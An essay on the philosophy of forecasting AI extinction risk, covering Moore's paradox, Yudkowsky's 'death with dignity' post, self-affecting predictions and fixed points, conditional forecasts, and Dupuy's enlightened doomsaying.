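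De Almeida (2001) argues in *What Moore's Paradox Is About* that nobody can rationally believe a Moore-paradoxical proposition because other evidence always overrides any evidence for believing one, not because the belief would be inconsistent or self-contradictory. This gives a test that separates the two cases, and the researcher's sentence seems to pass it. If governments have ignored every earlier warning, she may have good evidence that the catastrophe is coming, and she knows why she is speaking. Critics who call her incoherent treat her as if she had said "The risk is 63%, but I think it is lower", which would be closer to Moore's sentence.

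Saying "I am not speaking" makes the sentence false. *Pragmatic Reflexivity In Self-defeating And Self-justifying Expressions* (2006) analyses expressions of this kind. A self-defeating prophecy works differently, since saying "AI will kill everyone" in an empty room has no effect on whether it will. This may be why some people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, find "only irony" in self-defeating predictions and do not count them as paradoxes.

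### Why warn if doom is almost certain?

A warning that extinction is nearly certain can still be worth giving, because its value depends on how much it changes the risk, and a high risk leaves plenty of room for change. Suppose the risk is 95% and a campaign would lower it to 93%. Humanity would still probably die out, but because about 8.3 billion people are alive, the campaign would save 166 million lives on average. Lowering the risk from 50% to 48% would save the same number.

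The reasons for a high forecast may still imply that a warning will achieve little. If a forecast already takes the warning into account, the chance that the warning prevents the catastrophe cannot be greater than the chance of survival, which is 7% for a forecast of 93%. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports that Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. If that is also the chance that everyone dies, all the warnings together have at most a 0.5% chance of preventing it. A 0.5% chance would still save about 41 million lives on average.

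Yudkowsky and Soares write in their book's online supplement that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". This view helps make their forecast consistent with their campaign, but it also means they cannot expect much from any one warning. Kraus objects that a claim this sweeping would need its own book. He thinks disruptions such as job losses, deepfake scams or bioterrorism could alarm the public before anyone builds a superintelligence.

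A warning cannot prevent an event that is certain and unavoidable, though it might have other uses, such as giving passengers on a sinking ship time to write to their families. A forecaster may instead be certain that people will ignore a danger they could avoid. Her warning would help if people listened, but she cannot coherently expect it to help.

A warning could also make things worse, so the two-point fall has to be a net figure. Suppose a campaign has a 20% chance of lowering the risk from 95% to 83%, a 10% chance of raising it to 99% by encouraging a race, and a 70% chance of having no effect. The average risk is then 93%. Kokotajlo worried that *AI 2027* might encourage a race, but he told jasmi.news that he would feel silly telling everyone they seemed to be heading off a cliff, then asking them not to mention it in case the bus driver accelerated. He thought the best hope was to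 get the driver to brake.

### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that "survival is unattainable" and that people should instead try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Kraus describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's Day joke but says that Yudkowsky's pessimism has remained stable since. If survival were unattainable, the futility objection would apply in full.

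Yudkowsky's solution was to keep the belief and change the goal to dignity, which he measured by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, so a 5% chance gives odds of 1 to 19. With base 2 logarithms, each doubling of the odds adds one "bit" of dignity. The table compares this measure with the average number of lives saved, counting only people alive today.

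| Change in the chance of survival | Bits of dignity | Average lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 52% | 0.12 | 166 million |
| From 5% to 7% | 0.52 | 166 million |
| From 0.5% to 1% | 1.01 | 41.5 million |
| From one in a trillion to two in a trillion | 1.00 | Less than 0.01 |

Someone who thinks humanity has a 0.5% chance of survival can therefore still make measurable progress, even though the likely outcome hardly changes. The scale also shows that Yudkowsky cannot have meant "unattainable" literally. He wrote of a project that doubles the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%", adding one bit. Doubling exactly zero adds nothing, so his zeros must be very small numbers rounded down.

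The last row of the table shows a weakness of the measure, which is that a project can earn a full bit while barely improving anyone's chance of living. Speyer, in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a short speech about the post, compares such cases to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a mugger demands five dollars and threatens, without evidence, something so terrible that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. Speyer argues that if the odds of survival are small enough, appealing to how good the future could be commits the same fallacy. He also points out that people sensibly wear seatbelts when the chance of a serious crash is about one in a hundred million. A 0.5% chance of survival is 500,000 times larger, so the fallacy is no reason to give up at that level.

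Yudkowsky rejected the argument that people should act as though a favourite scheme will work because otherwise everyone will die. He thought people who make one such assumption go on to make more, until their plans have little to do with the real world. He also rejected lying to keep people calm. He thought that if people did survive, it would be partly because they had talked openly about the danger. He therefore hoped warnings would help, while believing they very probably would not be enough. When he called in *Time* in 2023 for a moratorium on AI training, he thought governments were very unlikely to adopt one.

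Several replies to the post disputed its advice. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the grim odds and the aim of raising them for the sake of argument, but rejects the mindset as demotivating and depressing. ("Outs" are the cards that could still win a poker player the hand.) *Success without dignity* instead disputes the odds, arguing that humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows. If so, extra effort raises the chance of survival far more. One bit, which doubles the odds, raises a 50% chance to 67%, but a 0.5% chance only to 1%. Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest when he thought the chance was nearer 50%.

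MIRI kept working after the post. In *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, Harlan (2024) wrote that the institute had become increasingly pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time, and that its new top priority was public communication and policy change. In terms of the earlier formula, MIRI had become more worried about P(D | B), the chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone. That was a reason to put more effort into lowering P(B), the chance that anyone builds one, as MIRI was doing.

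### Does hope or activism bias the estimate?

A forecaster's beliefs can be coherent, meaning that they fit together, and still be badly wrong. If the researcher exaggerates both the 70% and the 90% because she wants a halt, she can still multiply them correctly and get 63%. Her forecasts are reliable only if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. Hope for survival might lower her estimate. Campaigning might raise it, since a larger number makes a stronger warning, or lower it, if she wants to sound more reasonable. Readers who know her motives still can't tell how far off the estimate is, and can't always tell in which direction.

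According to jasmi.news, some critics of *AI 2027* say forecasts and expert surveys mix evidence with advocacy. Kokotajlo replies that most fiction sets out to entertain or prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would happen. His interviewer, Jasmine Sun, thinks the forecast's dates are evidence of sincerity, because people will mock the team for whatever it gets wrong. The dates are weaker evidence of accuracy, since people can sincerely give wrong dates.

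Campaigners' high estimates do not by themselves show that campaigning biases judgement, because people who already think the risk is high have more reason to become campaigners. By Harlan's account, MIRI was pessimistic before it turned to politics. Bias could still set in later, because an organisation that has staked its reputation on a shutdown would find it awkward to announce that the risk had halved.

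A better check is to look at a forecaster's other predictions and at the reasoning behind this one. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, that Sun found accurate in many ways, though he says it also got a bunch of things wrong. That is some evidence about his judgement of AI progress, but little about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

Kraus calls Yudkowsky's 99.5% confidence in extinction premature. He thinks nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in seizing power, or how the world will change before superintelligence arrives. If extinction requires the pessimistic answer to all three questions, a forecaster who is 99.5% sure of extinction has to be about 99.8% sure of each answer, given the others.

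## Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Venn doubted that a forecaster could correct for the effect of her own announcement. The calculations so far have avoided this problem because they assumed that the researcher's book had the same chance of bringing about a halt whatever number she printed in it. But a government that reads "90%" will probably do more than one that reads "5%". The real risk then depends on the announced risk, so an accurate forecast has to be one that is still right after people have read it and reacted to it.

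### Response functions and fixed points

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a function f, here called the response function, to describe the problem. When a forecaster announces the probability p, f(p) is the probability of the event once people have reacted to the announcement. The function averages over anything else that might affect the event, such as an election or an accident. The announcement is accurate when f(p) = p, and such a p is called a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty. If f(p) could be far from p, readers could not conclude anything useful from the number.

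Economists had already asked whether a fixed point always exists. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the question to Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1928 thesis argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing one can make it false. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) argued that a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it. They modelled the market for an ordinary commodity, where the price depends on what suppliers expect it to be (Palacio-Vera, 2023, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*).

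Suppose that if farmers expect £10 a sack, they plant so much wheat that the price falls to £6, and if they expect £6, they plant so little that it rises to £9. The first forecast is too high and the second is too low. If the price changes smoothly with the forecast, some forecast between £6 and £10 must be exactly right.

The same argument works for probabilities. The difference f(p) − p cannot be negative when p is 0, because no risk is below zero, and cannot be positive when p is 1, because no risk is above 100%. If f is continuous (has no jumps), the difference must be zero for some p, which means f(p) = p. On a graph, a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge has to touch the diagonal. Grunberg and Modigliani used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

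Herbert Simon used the same theorem in a 1954 article on election polls, having learned of the problem from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Suppose that Smith would win 55% of the vote if nobody published a poll, and that sympathy for the underdog lowers his share by a fifth of a point for every point above 50% that a published poll gives him. If a pollster publishes 55%, he will get 54%, but if she publishes 54.2%, her forecast will be correct.

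According to Palacio-Vera, Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties in forecasting social events are "those of private predictions", meaning unpublished ones. A published forecast must also be corrected for its own effect, but a forecaster who could get the private prediction right could in principle get the correction right too. However, Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

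### The accurate warning and the effective one

Suppose that the response function for AI extinction is

f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p.

If the forecaster announces that there is no risk, nobody takes precautions and the real risk is 60%. For every ten percentage points she adds to the announced risk, the real risk falls by five.

| Announced risk | Real risk | Error in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60 points too low |
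| 40% | 40% | None |
| 60% | 30% | 30 points too high |
| 100% | 10% | 90 points too high |

A forecaster who ignored her own influence would announce a 60% risk, and the announcement would cut the risk to 30%. If she then corrected her forecast to 30%, people would relax and the risk would rise to 45%. Announcing 45% would bring it down to 37.5%. Each correction halves the error, and the forecasts settle at 40%, the solution of p = 0.6 − 0.5p, where p is the announced risk. If she knows how the risk depends on the announcement, she can work this out without publishing anything. The forecasts settle because the real risk always moves less than the announcement does. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that under this condition there is exactly one fixed point.

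The forecaster can therefore answer Venn, but the accurate announcement leaves a 40% risk, while announcing 100% would leave 10%. That difference amounts to about 2.5 billion expected deaths. When people react to announcements in this way, the most accurate one is not the most protective, so she has to give up some accuracy or some safety.

This does not mean she should announce 100%. She would be stating a number she believes is ninety points too high, which is the insincerity her critics accused her of. People would also use the number for other decisions, such as whether to save for old age or how much freedom to give up for the sake of a halt, and it would mislead them. The function also assumes that people trust the forecaster. If readers noticed her exaggerating and reacted half as strongly, the function would become f(p) = 0.6 − 0.25p. Announcing 100% would then leave a risk of 35%,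 and the accurate announcement would rise to 48%.

Palacio-Vera makes a related criticism of Grunberg and Modigliani. In their model, the correct forecast depends on how far suppliers believe it, so the forecaster has to know that as well as how the market works. A correct public forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. This is a serious difficulty for AI forecasters, because the 0.6 and the 0.5 in the example are invented and nobody has measured the real values. The existing evidence on how governments and companies have reacted so far could not show how they would react to a different number.

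The difficulty matters less for a forecaster with little influence. Most people who state a p(doom) add one voice to many, so their response functions are nearly flat. If f(p) = 0.6 − 0.01p, the fixed point is 59.4%, less than a point below the 60% a forecaster would give if she ignored her own effect. The correction could be large for an official assessment that governments had promised to act on, or for the forecasts of the whole field, which influence policy together. Ord's estimate of one in six allowed for part of this effect, because it included the response he expected from humanity.

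### Several accurate forecasts

The example assumes that a more alarming forecast always lowers the risk. A response function that falls without jumps has exactly one fixed point, because the curve goes down while the diagonal goes up. If some reactions raise the risk, there may be several. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Under their formula, predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. If the newspaper prints 10%, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it prints 90%, so many of them prepare to withdraw that the chance of a run is 90%. The editor cannot choose between the predictions on accuracy alone, though the depositors would be much better off with 10%.

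Palacio-Vera explains the difference by dividing people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect others to use it are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Some of his hermits cooperate only when they think a shared resource is in danger, which is how people who warn of extinction hope governments will behave. Rival AI companies may be closer to trackers, if each would slow down provided the others did. A forecast that everyone will race could then cause the race, but a forecast of restraint might also prove accurate. If both forecasts would be accurate, a forecaster could reasonably publish the one that gives the lowest risk.

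He also shows that correct public forecasts are possible even if forecasters do not know how much people believe them, as long as the group contains a significant proportion of hermits. But in his model, people can revise their expectations after each wrong forecast. Wheat farmers can do this because they have a new harvest every year, but it would be impossible after an extinction.

### When no single number is accurate

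Suppose that leaders will agree to a halt only if the announced risk exceeds 50%, and that the real risk is 5% with a halt and 80% without one. If the forecaster announces any number up to 50%, leaders do not halt, the risk is 80%, and the forecast is at least thirty points too low. If she announces any higher number, they halt, the risk falls to 5%, and the forecast is more than forty-five points too high. The curve of real risk against announced risk jumps over the diagonal at 50%, so the argument from continuity fails and no announcement can be accurate.

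*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a starker version about Covid-19, in which officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above one half. Many infections always occur without distancing and never occur with it, so the forecaster cannot be right. This is sometimes called the "prophet's dilemma".

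Real leaders are less mechanical than this, and a forecaster would not know their threshold exactly. Suppose that the chance of a halt rises steadily from zero to 100% as the announced risk goes from 45% to 55%. The response function no longer jumps, and there is a fixed point at about 49%, where leaders have a 41% chance of agreeing to a halt. But the forecaster would have to announce almost exactly that number to be accurate. If she announced 48%, the real risk would be 57.5%, and if she announced 50%, it would be 42.5%. The accurate number is also useless to the leaders, because it averages the very different risks with and without a halt, and their decision will settle which of the two they face.

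Perdomo proves that a forecaster can match her forecasts to outcomes on average, even when a small change in the forecast makes the risk jump, if she chooses her announcement partly at random and has enough cases to learn from. In the threshold example, she could say 50% about three times in five and 51% the rest of the time. Leaders would halt after "51%" but not after "50%", and both the average announcement and the average risk would be about 50%. This method might suit a hospital that predicts heart disease in thousands of patients. It would not help with extinction, because there would be only one announcement, and it would be wrong by 30 points or by 46. Perdomo also shows that a forecaster can pass very demanding tests of this kind while explaining none of the variation in what happens. If saying 50% made each outcome a coin toss, while some other announcement would have made the outcomes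 predictable, she could correctly say 50% every time without anyone learning anything from her forecasts.

Another solution is to forecast only a short time ahead. Boeken and colleagues cite a study of Covid-19 in Germany and Poland whose forecasters chose periods too short for new public health measures to make much difference. People who warn about AI extinction cannot do the same, because their warnings are meant to prompt governments to act.

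### Two numbers instead of one

In the threshold example, the forecaster can replace the single number with two conditional forecasts, a 5% risk if there is a halt and an 80% risk if there isn't. Leaders' reaction to the forecasts determines whether there is a halt, but it doesn't change the risk in either case, so both forecasts are accurate however they react. This is Venn's hypothetical statement with probabilities added. Climate scientists already publish forecasts of this form when they estimate future temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution.

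Only one of the two numbers will be tested. Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish a forecast that is correct for the conditions that can occur after its publication from one that is also correct for the conditions that cannot. If publishing the two numbers is certain to cause a halt, the 80% applies to a situation that will not occur, so it could be badly wrong without anyone finding out. How to reward a forecaster for getting it right is a separate problem.

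The pair also helps only if summaries include it. If she adds that she expects a halt, and so puts the overall risk at 5%, a newspaper may print only the 5%. Leaders who react to that number will see no reason to halt.

### What the condition has to capture

Theorem 1 of Boeken and colleagues states when a forecaster can rely on this solution. Suppose she knows only a diagram with an arrow from each thing, including her forecast, to whatever it influences. She can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists if and only if her forecast has no remaining connection with the outcome once the condition is settled. The risk under each condition is then the same whatever she announces, and there is only one correct set of conditional forecasts. In particular, all of her forecast's influence must pass through the condition.

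The "if" half is simple because the forecaster only has to state a risk that she cannot change. To prove the "only if" half, Boeken and colleagues suppose that some influence bypasses the condition, then describe a possible world in which that influence always makes her wrong. With the numbers used here, the risk in that world would be 5% if she announces 80% for at least one condition and 80% otherwise, so no set of conditional forecasts can be right. A correct conditional forecast may still exist in the actual world, but the diagram alone does not guarantee one.

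Climate forecasts come close to meeting the requirement. A forecast of warming affects the temperature almost entirely by changing what people emit, so a scientist who states the emissions the forecast assumes has accounted for most of its effect. Warnings about AI extinction fall much further short, because "halt" and "no halt" leave out much of what people might do in response.

A warning that fails to bring about a halt may still cause a partial slowdown. Companies might delay their releases and test for longer, so that the risk without a halt is 65% instead of the 80% it would have been if nobody had heard the warning. A warning may also encourage racing, as Kokotajlo feared *AI 2027* might. A government might conclude that superintelligence is near and decide to build it before its rivals, which could raise the risk without a halt to 90%. No halt occurs in either case, but the forecaster's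 80% is wrong because she published it. The risk with a halt could change as well, since frightened governments might enforce a halt more strictly.

She could use finer conditions. Boeken and colleagues allow a condition to combine several variables, so she might give separate figures for a halt, a slowdown with a year of extra testing, business as usual and a race. Each added condition captures more of the warning's influence, but it also requires her to estimate the risk in a situation that has never occurred. With enough detail, the conditions become complete scenarios like *AI 2027*, each very unlikely to happen as described.

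She could also look for a fixed point within a condition. Let q be the risk she announces for the case without a halt, and suppose that companies take more care when q is higher, so that the real risk in that case is 0.9 − 0.2q. Announcing 75% is then accurate. But this method needs a response function, which the pair of conditional forecasts was supposed to make unnecessary. Boeken and colleagues concede that it may be hard in practice to justify assuming that the forecast does not affect the conditional risk.

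### The risk given no halt and the effect of not halting

The theorem also fails if something else influences both the condition and the outcome. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easier to control, and nobody knows which. If it is hard to control, a frightening accident will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence. Otherwise, there will be no accident.

| | Hard to control (accident) | Easier to control (no accident) | Average |
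|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without a halt | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Risk with a halt | 10% | 2% | 6% |

If the forecaster publishes a mild warning, leaders halt only after an accident. A historian who learns only that there was no halt can infer that there was no accident, so AI was probably easier to control and the risk was 30%. The historian is using the absence of a halt as evidence, so the 30% doesn't measure the effect of not halting. A government deciding now whether to commit itself to a halt, before it knows whether there will be an accident, should compare 60% with 6%. If it used the historian's figures, it would compare 30% with 10% and greatly underestimate what a halt would achieve.

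The historian's figures also depend on the warning. If the forecaster publishes an alarming warning and leaders halt in either case, the risk given a halt is 6%, compared with 10% after the mild warning. The figure is lower because the alarming warning changes the circumstances in which leaders halt, not because it makes a halt more effective.

The bias could also run the other way. Governments that fail to agree on a halt may also be bad at guarding dangerous systems or sharing information about accidents. The lack of a halt would then be a sign of these other weaknesses as well as a cause of danger, so the risk given no halt would overstate what a halt alone could prevent.

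Boeken and colleagues assume in their main results that nothing influences both the condition and the outcome. They also extend the theorem to forecasts that account for circumstances the forecaster can observe. In this example, she could wait to see whether there is an accident, or publish all four figures in the table. This works only because knowing whether there is an accident tells her everything that matters. If leaders have secret intelligence about how dangerous the systems are, their decision will be evidence that she cannot allow for.

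The earlier P(D | B), the chance of extinction given that someone builds a superintelligence, has the same ambiguity. A cautious company might build one only after seeing convincing evidence that it was safe, and then the fact that it had been built would be reassuring. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, however, is about the effect of building one. A forecaster can make clear that a forecast is about an effect by writing "if governments enforced a halt, whatever their reasons" rather than "given a halt".

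### Beliefs that count against themselves

A forecaster without a fixed point is in a position that philosophers have studied for beliefs. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish learning that one's judgement is unreliable, meaning it doesn't track the truth very well, from learning that it is anti-reliable, meaning it tends to be wrong. They argue that the two discoveries call for very different responses, and prove limits on how mistaken a person can reasonably think she is about a subject.

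Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, retells Egan and Elga's example of Professor X, a geologist. She studies the record of a Professor Z and reasonably concludes that Z's beliefs about geology are highly inaccurate. Then she finds out that she is Z. Egan and Elga write that "she should do something about it", namely change her opinions until they are no longer so inaccurate. Christensen also describes an extreme case in which someone becomes convinced that she will believe a claim if and only if it is false. If she believes it, she has reason to think it false, and if she does not, she has reason to think it true. It is hard to see what attitude would be rational for her.

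The forecaster in the threshold example is close to the extreme case. Professor X can improve her opinions because the rocks stay the same when she changes her mind. But if the forecaster lowers her forecast from 80% to 5%, the risk rises to 80%.

But her announcement, not her belief, changes the risk, and the two can differ. After she announces 80% and the leaders agree to a halt, she can reasonably believe that the risk is 5%. Other people can too, since an onlooker without influence can predict the halt, and Christensen notes that nobody has trouble believing that someone *else* is always wrong. So there is an accurate private prediction but no accurate public one, which is the gap that Grunberg and Modigliani hoped to close. The forecaster has lost only the ability to say what she believes without making it false. If she is committed to publishing whatever she believes, she also can't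 settle on a belief without making it false, because she has to announce it.

Some philosophers think that it can be rational to distrust one's own present opinions. Christensen imagines reputable psychologists telling him that he, like most people brought up in his culture, probably thinks there is about a one in 10,000 chance that he is the Messiah. Even if he does, he should think that the real chance is below one in a million. *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise* (Bommarito, 2010) describes cases in which people become more rational by regarding themselves as anti-experts. An AI forecaster might similarly suspect that her p(doom) is too high without being able to say by how much. Her position would be uncomfortable, but trying to improve her estimate would not change the real risk.

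If the forecaster is also the decision-maker, the problem in the threshold example can arise from her beliefs alone, without any announcement. Suppose a president can impose a halt by herself, and does so only while she thinks the risk is above 50%. When she thinks it is 80%, she orders a halt. She then sees that the risk has fallen to 5%, so she follows her rule and cancels the halt, and the risk returns to 80%. The fault is in the rule, which makes the halt depend on the overall risk. If she instead keeps the halt because it lowers the risk from 80% to 5%, she can believe that the risk is 5% and continue to be right.

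## Foretelling catastrophe as certain in order to prevent it

A forecaster who publishes separate estimates of extinction risk with and without a halt to AI development can be right whatever governments do, but she may not persuade them to act. Some philosophers have argued that people do not act on what merely might happen, so forecasters have to present the catastrophe as certain. The oldest example is Jonah, whom Venn cited because his prophecy prevented its own fulfilment.

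### Jonah and Jonas

In the Hebrew Bible, God orders Jonah to preach against the Assyrian city of Nineveh. Jonah runs away by sea, but God brings him back, and he announces, without conditions, that Nineveh will fall in forty days. The people believe him, fast and put on sackcloth, the king tells them to give up violence, and God spares the city. Jonah is angry and says he ran away because he knew God would relent. His reputation was also at stake, since Deuteronomy says a false prophet can be recognised by his failed predictions. Under Jeremiah's more lenient rule, God will spare a nation that reforms even after he has announced its destruction, so Jonah's prediction had an unstated condition, like the parent's "You'll fall!"

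The king seems to have understood the prophecy as a warning. He hopes aloud that God may change his mind, which would make no sense if the king thought the city's fall was unavoidable. The prophecy worked because he thought the danger was real and doubted that the outcome was settled.

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas defended prophets of doom in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He argued that modern technology has such large and lasting effects that people have a duty to foresee them, although they cannot do so reliably. He therefore proposed giving the bad prognosis more weight than the good one when the stakes are that high. He reasoned that a huge undertaking has many more ways to fail than to succeed, and that technology, unlike evolution, takes large steps that leave little room for mistakes and soon gathers a momentum that makes it hard to turn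 back. His main reason was that a person may risk his own life, but nobody may risk the existence of humanity, however large the possible gain.

This is a rule about how to act, so someone can follow it while believing that the good prognosis is more likely. It does not justify inflating the probability of the bad one. It also gives little guidance when both courses of action have a terrible prognosis, for example if halting AI meant losing the means to stop a pandemic.

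Jonas wrote that people make a prophecy of doom to avert its coming, and that it would be "the height of injustice" to mock the alarmists afterwards because things did not turn out so badly. "To have been wrong may have been their merit," he added. Dupuy quotes the passage in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. The "may" matters because an alarmist whose warning was never warranted could quote the same line.

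### Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy took up Jonas's problem in a 2002 book, translated in 2023 as *How to Think About Catastrophe*. He calls his position enlightened doomsaying. Childs, reviewing the translation in *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’*, summarises the book's advice as predicting catastrophes "so that they will not come true".

Dupuy argues in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, a 2005 conference paper, that the main obstacle to preventing catastrophe is that people do not believe what they know. The precautionary principle, which tells governments not to wait for scientific certainty before they prevent grave damage, assumes instead that uncertainty is what stops them. The philosopher Henri Bergson recalled that before August 1914 war had seemed to him both probable and impossible. The writer Primo Levi, trying to explain why many Jews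 refused to believe in the extermination even on the platform at Auschwitz, quoted an old German adage that things which are not morally possible cannot exist. Such cases show that good evidence is sometimes not enough. Uncertainty can still delay action, however, since a government that doubts whether superintelligence is near has an ordinary reason to wait.

Dupuy also thinks probabilities are the wrong tool. Suppose two thirds of the balls in an urn are black. Someone who bets on black has bet correctly, even if a white ball comes out. But when a drunk driver brakes late and skids over a pedestrian crossing, people judge him differently depending on whether a child was there. Dupuy says humanity is like the driver in how it uses technology, and that risk managers who calculate the odds treat humanity as if it were betting on the urn. A forecaster could accept this and still use probabilities,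 since the chance of hitting a child is a good reason not to drive drunk.

People ordinarily think of the future as branching into several possibilities. A warning describes a catastrophe on one branch, and preventing the catastrophe means taking another. Dupuy calls this picture "occurring time". One of his examples, in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), is the French traffic service Bison futé, which announces how bad the roads would be if drivers kept to their plans. He sees no paradox in such conditional forecasts, but he does not count them as prophecy. A catastrophe that people regard as only one possible future does not seem real enough to frighten them. If they do prevent it, it will seem never to have been possible, and their efforts will look wasted.

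He therefore proposes a different way of thinking, which he calls "projected time". In it, people treat the future as being as fixed as the past, so anything that never happens was never possible. They still cause the future by reacting to the one they expect, so the future and their reactions to it determine each other. A prophet then has to find a fixed point, in much the same sense as before, which is a future that will still come about after people have heard of it. Dupuy's example is French economic planning under Pierre Massé. The planners looked for a picture of the economy that was attractive enough for people to want it and credible enough for them to act in ways that brought it about.

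A catastrophe cannot serve as the fixed point in the same way. If everyone acts to avoid the predicted ruin, it does not happen. In projected time, this means it was impossible and gave nobody a reason to act. Dupuy's solution is to add the words "barring an accident". In the future he would announce, people avoid the catastrophe because they fear it, but it keeps a very small weight, ε (epsilon). If ε were zero, they would have nothing to fear and would stop taking care.

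A response function can imitate this. Suppose the risk is 80% if people think the catastrophe is impossible, and 1% if they think it has any chance of happening. Then 1% is the only accurate announcement. But Dupuy began by saying that probabilities do not move people, and few governments would react that strongly to a 1% risk. He also denies that the trace is a probability in the usual sense. He says the catastrophe and its avoidance both belong to one future, superposed like two states in quantum mechanics. In 2005 he called ε a probability of a peculiar kind, but in 2020 he wrote that this indeterminacy cannot be expressed in probabilities. He doesn't explain what a government should do differently if it learns that a risk is superposed.

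Dupuy's clearest illustration is the Cold War, when by his count the world came very close to nuclear war several dozen times. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for much of the 1960s, concluded that luck had saved everyone. Dupuy suggests that the near misses also protected people by keeping the catastrophe vivid. He compares them with his shock at learning that his daughter had taken a flight one day before the same service disappeared into the sea. He gives no evidence that officials became more careful after each near miss, and surviving several could just as well make people complacent. AI may not provide similar warnings. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Astral Codex Ten, MIRI does not expect enough of a "warning shot" to feel safe waiting for one.

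### Against Jonas and the collapse theorists

Dupuy thinks Jonas's prophet faces a dilemma. If he means only that the catastrophe will come unless people change, he does the same job as the traffic service. If he announces it as the actual future and expects people to listen, he must be a false prophet, since he foretells something he knows his warning will prevent. Dupuy named this the Jonah paradox, after both the prophet Jonah and the philosopher Jonas, in a passage quoted in Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox* (2015).

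Dupuy is harsher about the French "collapsologists", who predict the collapse of industrial civilisation. One of them, the politician Yves Cochet, wrote in 2019 that collapse was certain by 2030, give or take a few years, and that people could now alter its course only marginally. Dupuy complains that such writers quote Jonas on averting doom but ignore their own influence on the public. When they call collapse certain, they discourage the people who might prevent it. Optimists who are sure everything will work out encourage the same inaction. Dupuy cites the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote in 1949 that whoever is certain of war helps to bring it about, and whoever is certain of peace drifts into war through carelessness.

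The collapse theorists credited Dupuy with the idea that the best way to avoid a catastrophe is to regard it as certain. He calls this absurd and says they confuse "certain" with "necessary". In his sense, an event is necessary if it could not have failed to happen, and it becomes necessary only by happening. Beforehand it may be very unlikely. People think this way when they feel that a freak accident was bound to happen, though nobody would have said so the day before.

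The distinction is coherent but too fine for a public warning. Dupuy has also written that the prophet must foretell catastrophe as though it belonged to an "ineluctable future", which most listeners would take to mean that it is certain. If writers who study catastrophes professionally misunderstood him, journalists reporting an AI warning would probably misunderstand it too.

### False statements, paralysis and lost trust

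A prophet who says flatly that everyone will die, but expects the warning to save them, does not believe what he says. He wants his listeners to believe it, so he is lying, even if out of kindness.

Dupuy's prophet need not say anything false, because the future he announces will come about, but Dupuy still describes him as using a ruse. The prophet claims to read a fixed future, from the word of God for instance, when he has actually worked out how his audience will react. Dupuy adds that the method works better if people do not know they are part of it.

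Dupuy also describes a more democratic version, in which a group adopts a picture of its own future and treats it as fixed while knowing that it depends on them. Nobody is deceived, but people may learn to discount the picture, much as a man who sets his watch five minutes fast soon learns to subtract five minutes. The group must also agree on the picture first, which rival governments and AI companies have not yet done.

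Dupuy cites an English researcher's finding that a community tends to recognise a risk to the extent that it thinks solutions exist. If that is right, telling people that a catastrophe is unavoidable will make them less likely to believe in it, and offering a workable remedy would make a warning more convincing than claiming greater certainty would. The philosopher Günther Anders's version of the story of Noah fits this finding. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that never comes, so he dresses in mourning and tells a crowd that they are the dead, and that they died tomorrow. That evening a carpenter knocks on his door and says, "Let me help you build an ark, so that it may become false." Noah's performance makes the flood seem real, but the carpenter offers to help because he thinks an ark would work.

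Some people keep working without much hope. In the *Transcript* of a question session for the podcast *Bankless*, Yudkowsky is asked how one fights on after giving up hope, and he answers that there is nothing better to do than pursue one's mediocre ideas until the world ends. He had already spent much of his life on the problem, so his persistence is weak evidence of how a legislator hearing of it for the first time would react. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, written in late 2024, a former English teacher who signs as Mitch calls apathy his "nemesis", and he includes in it the habit of telling oneself that nothing can be done.

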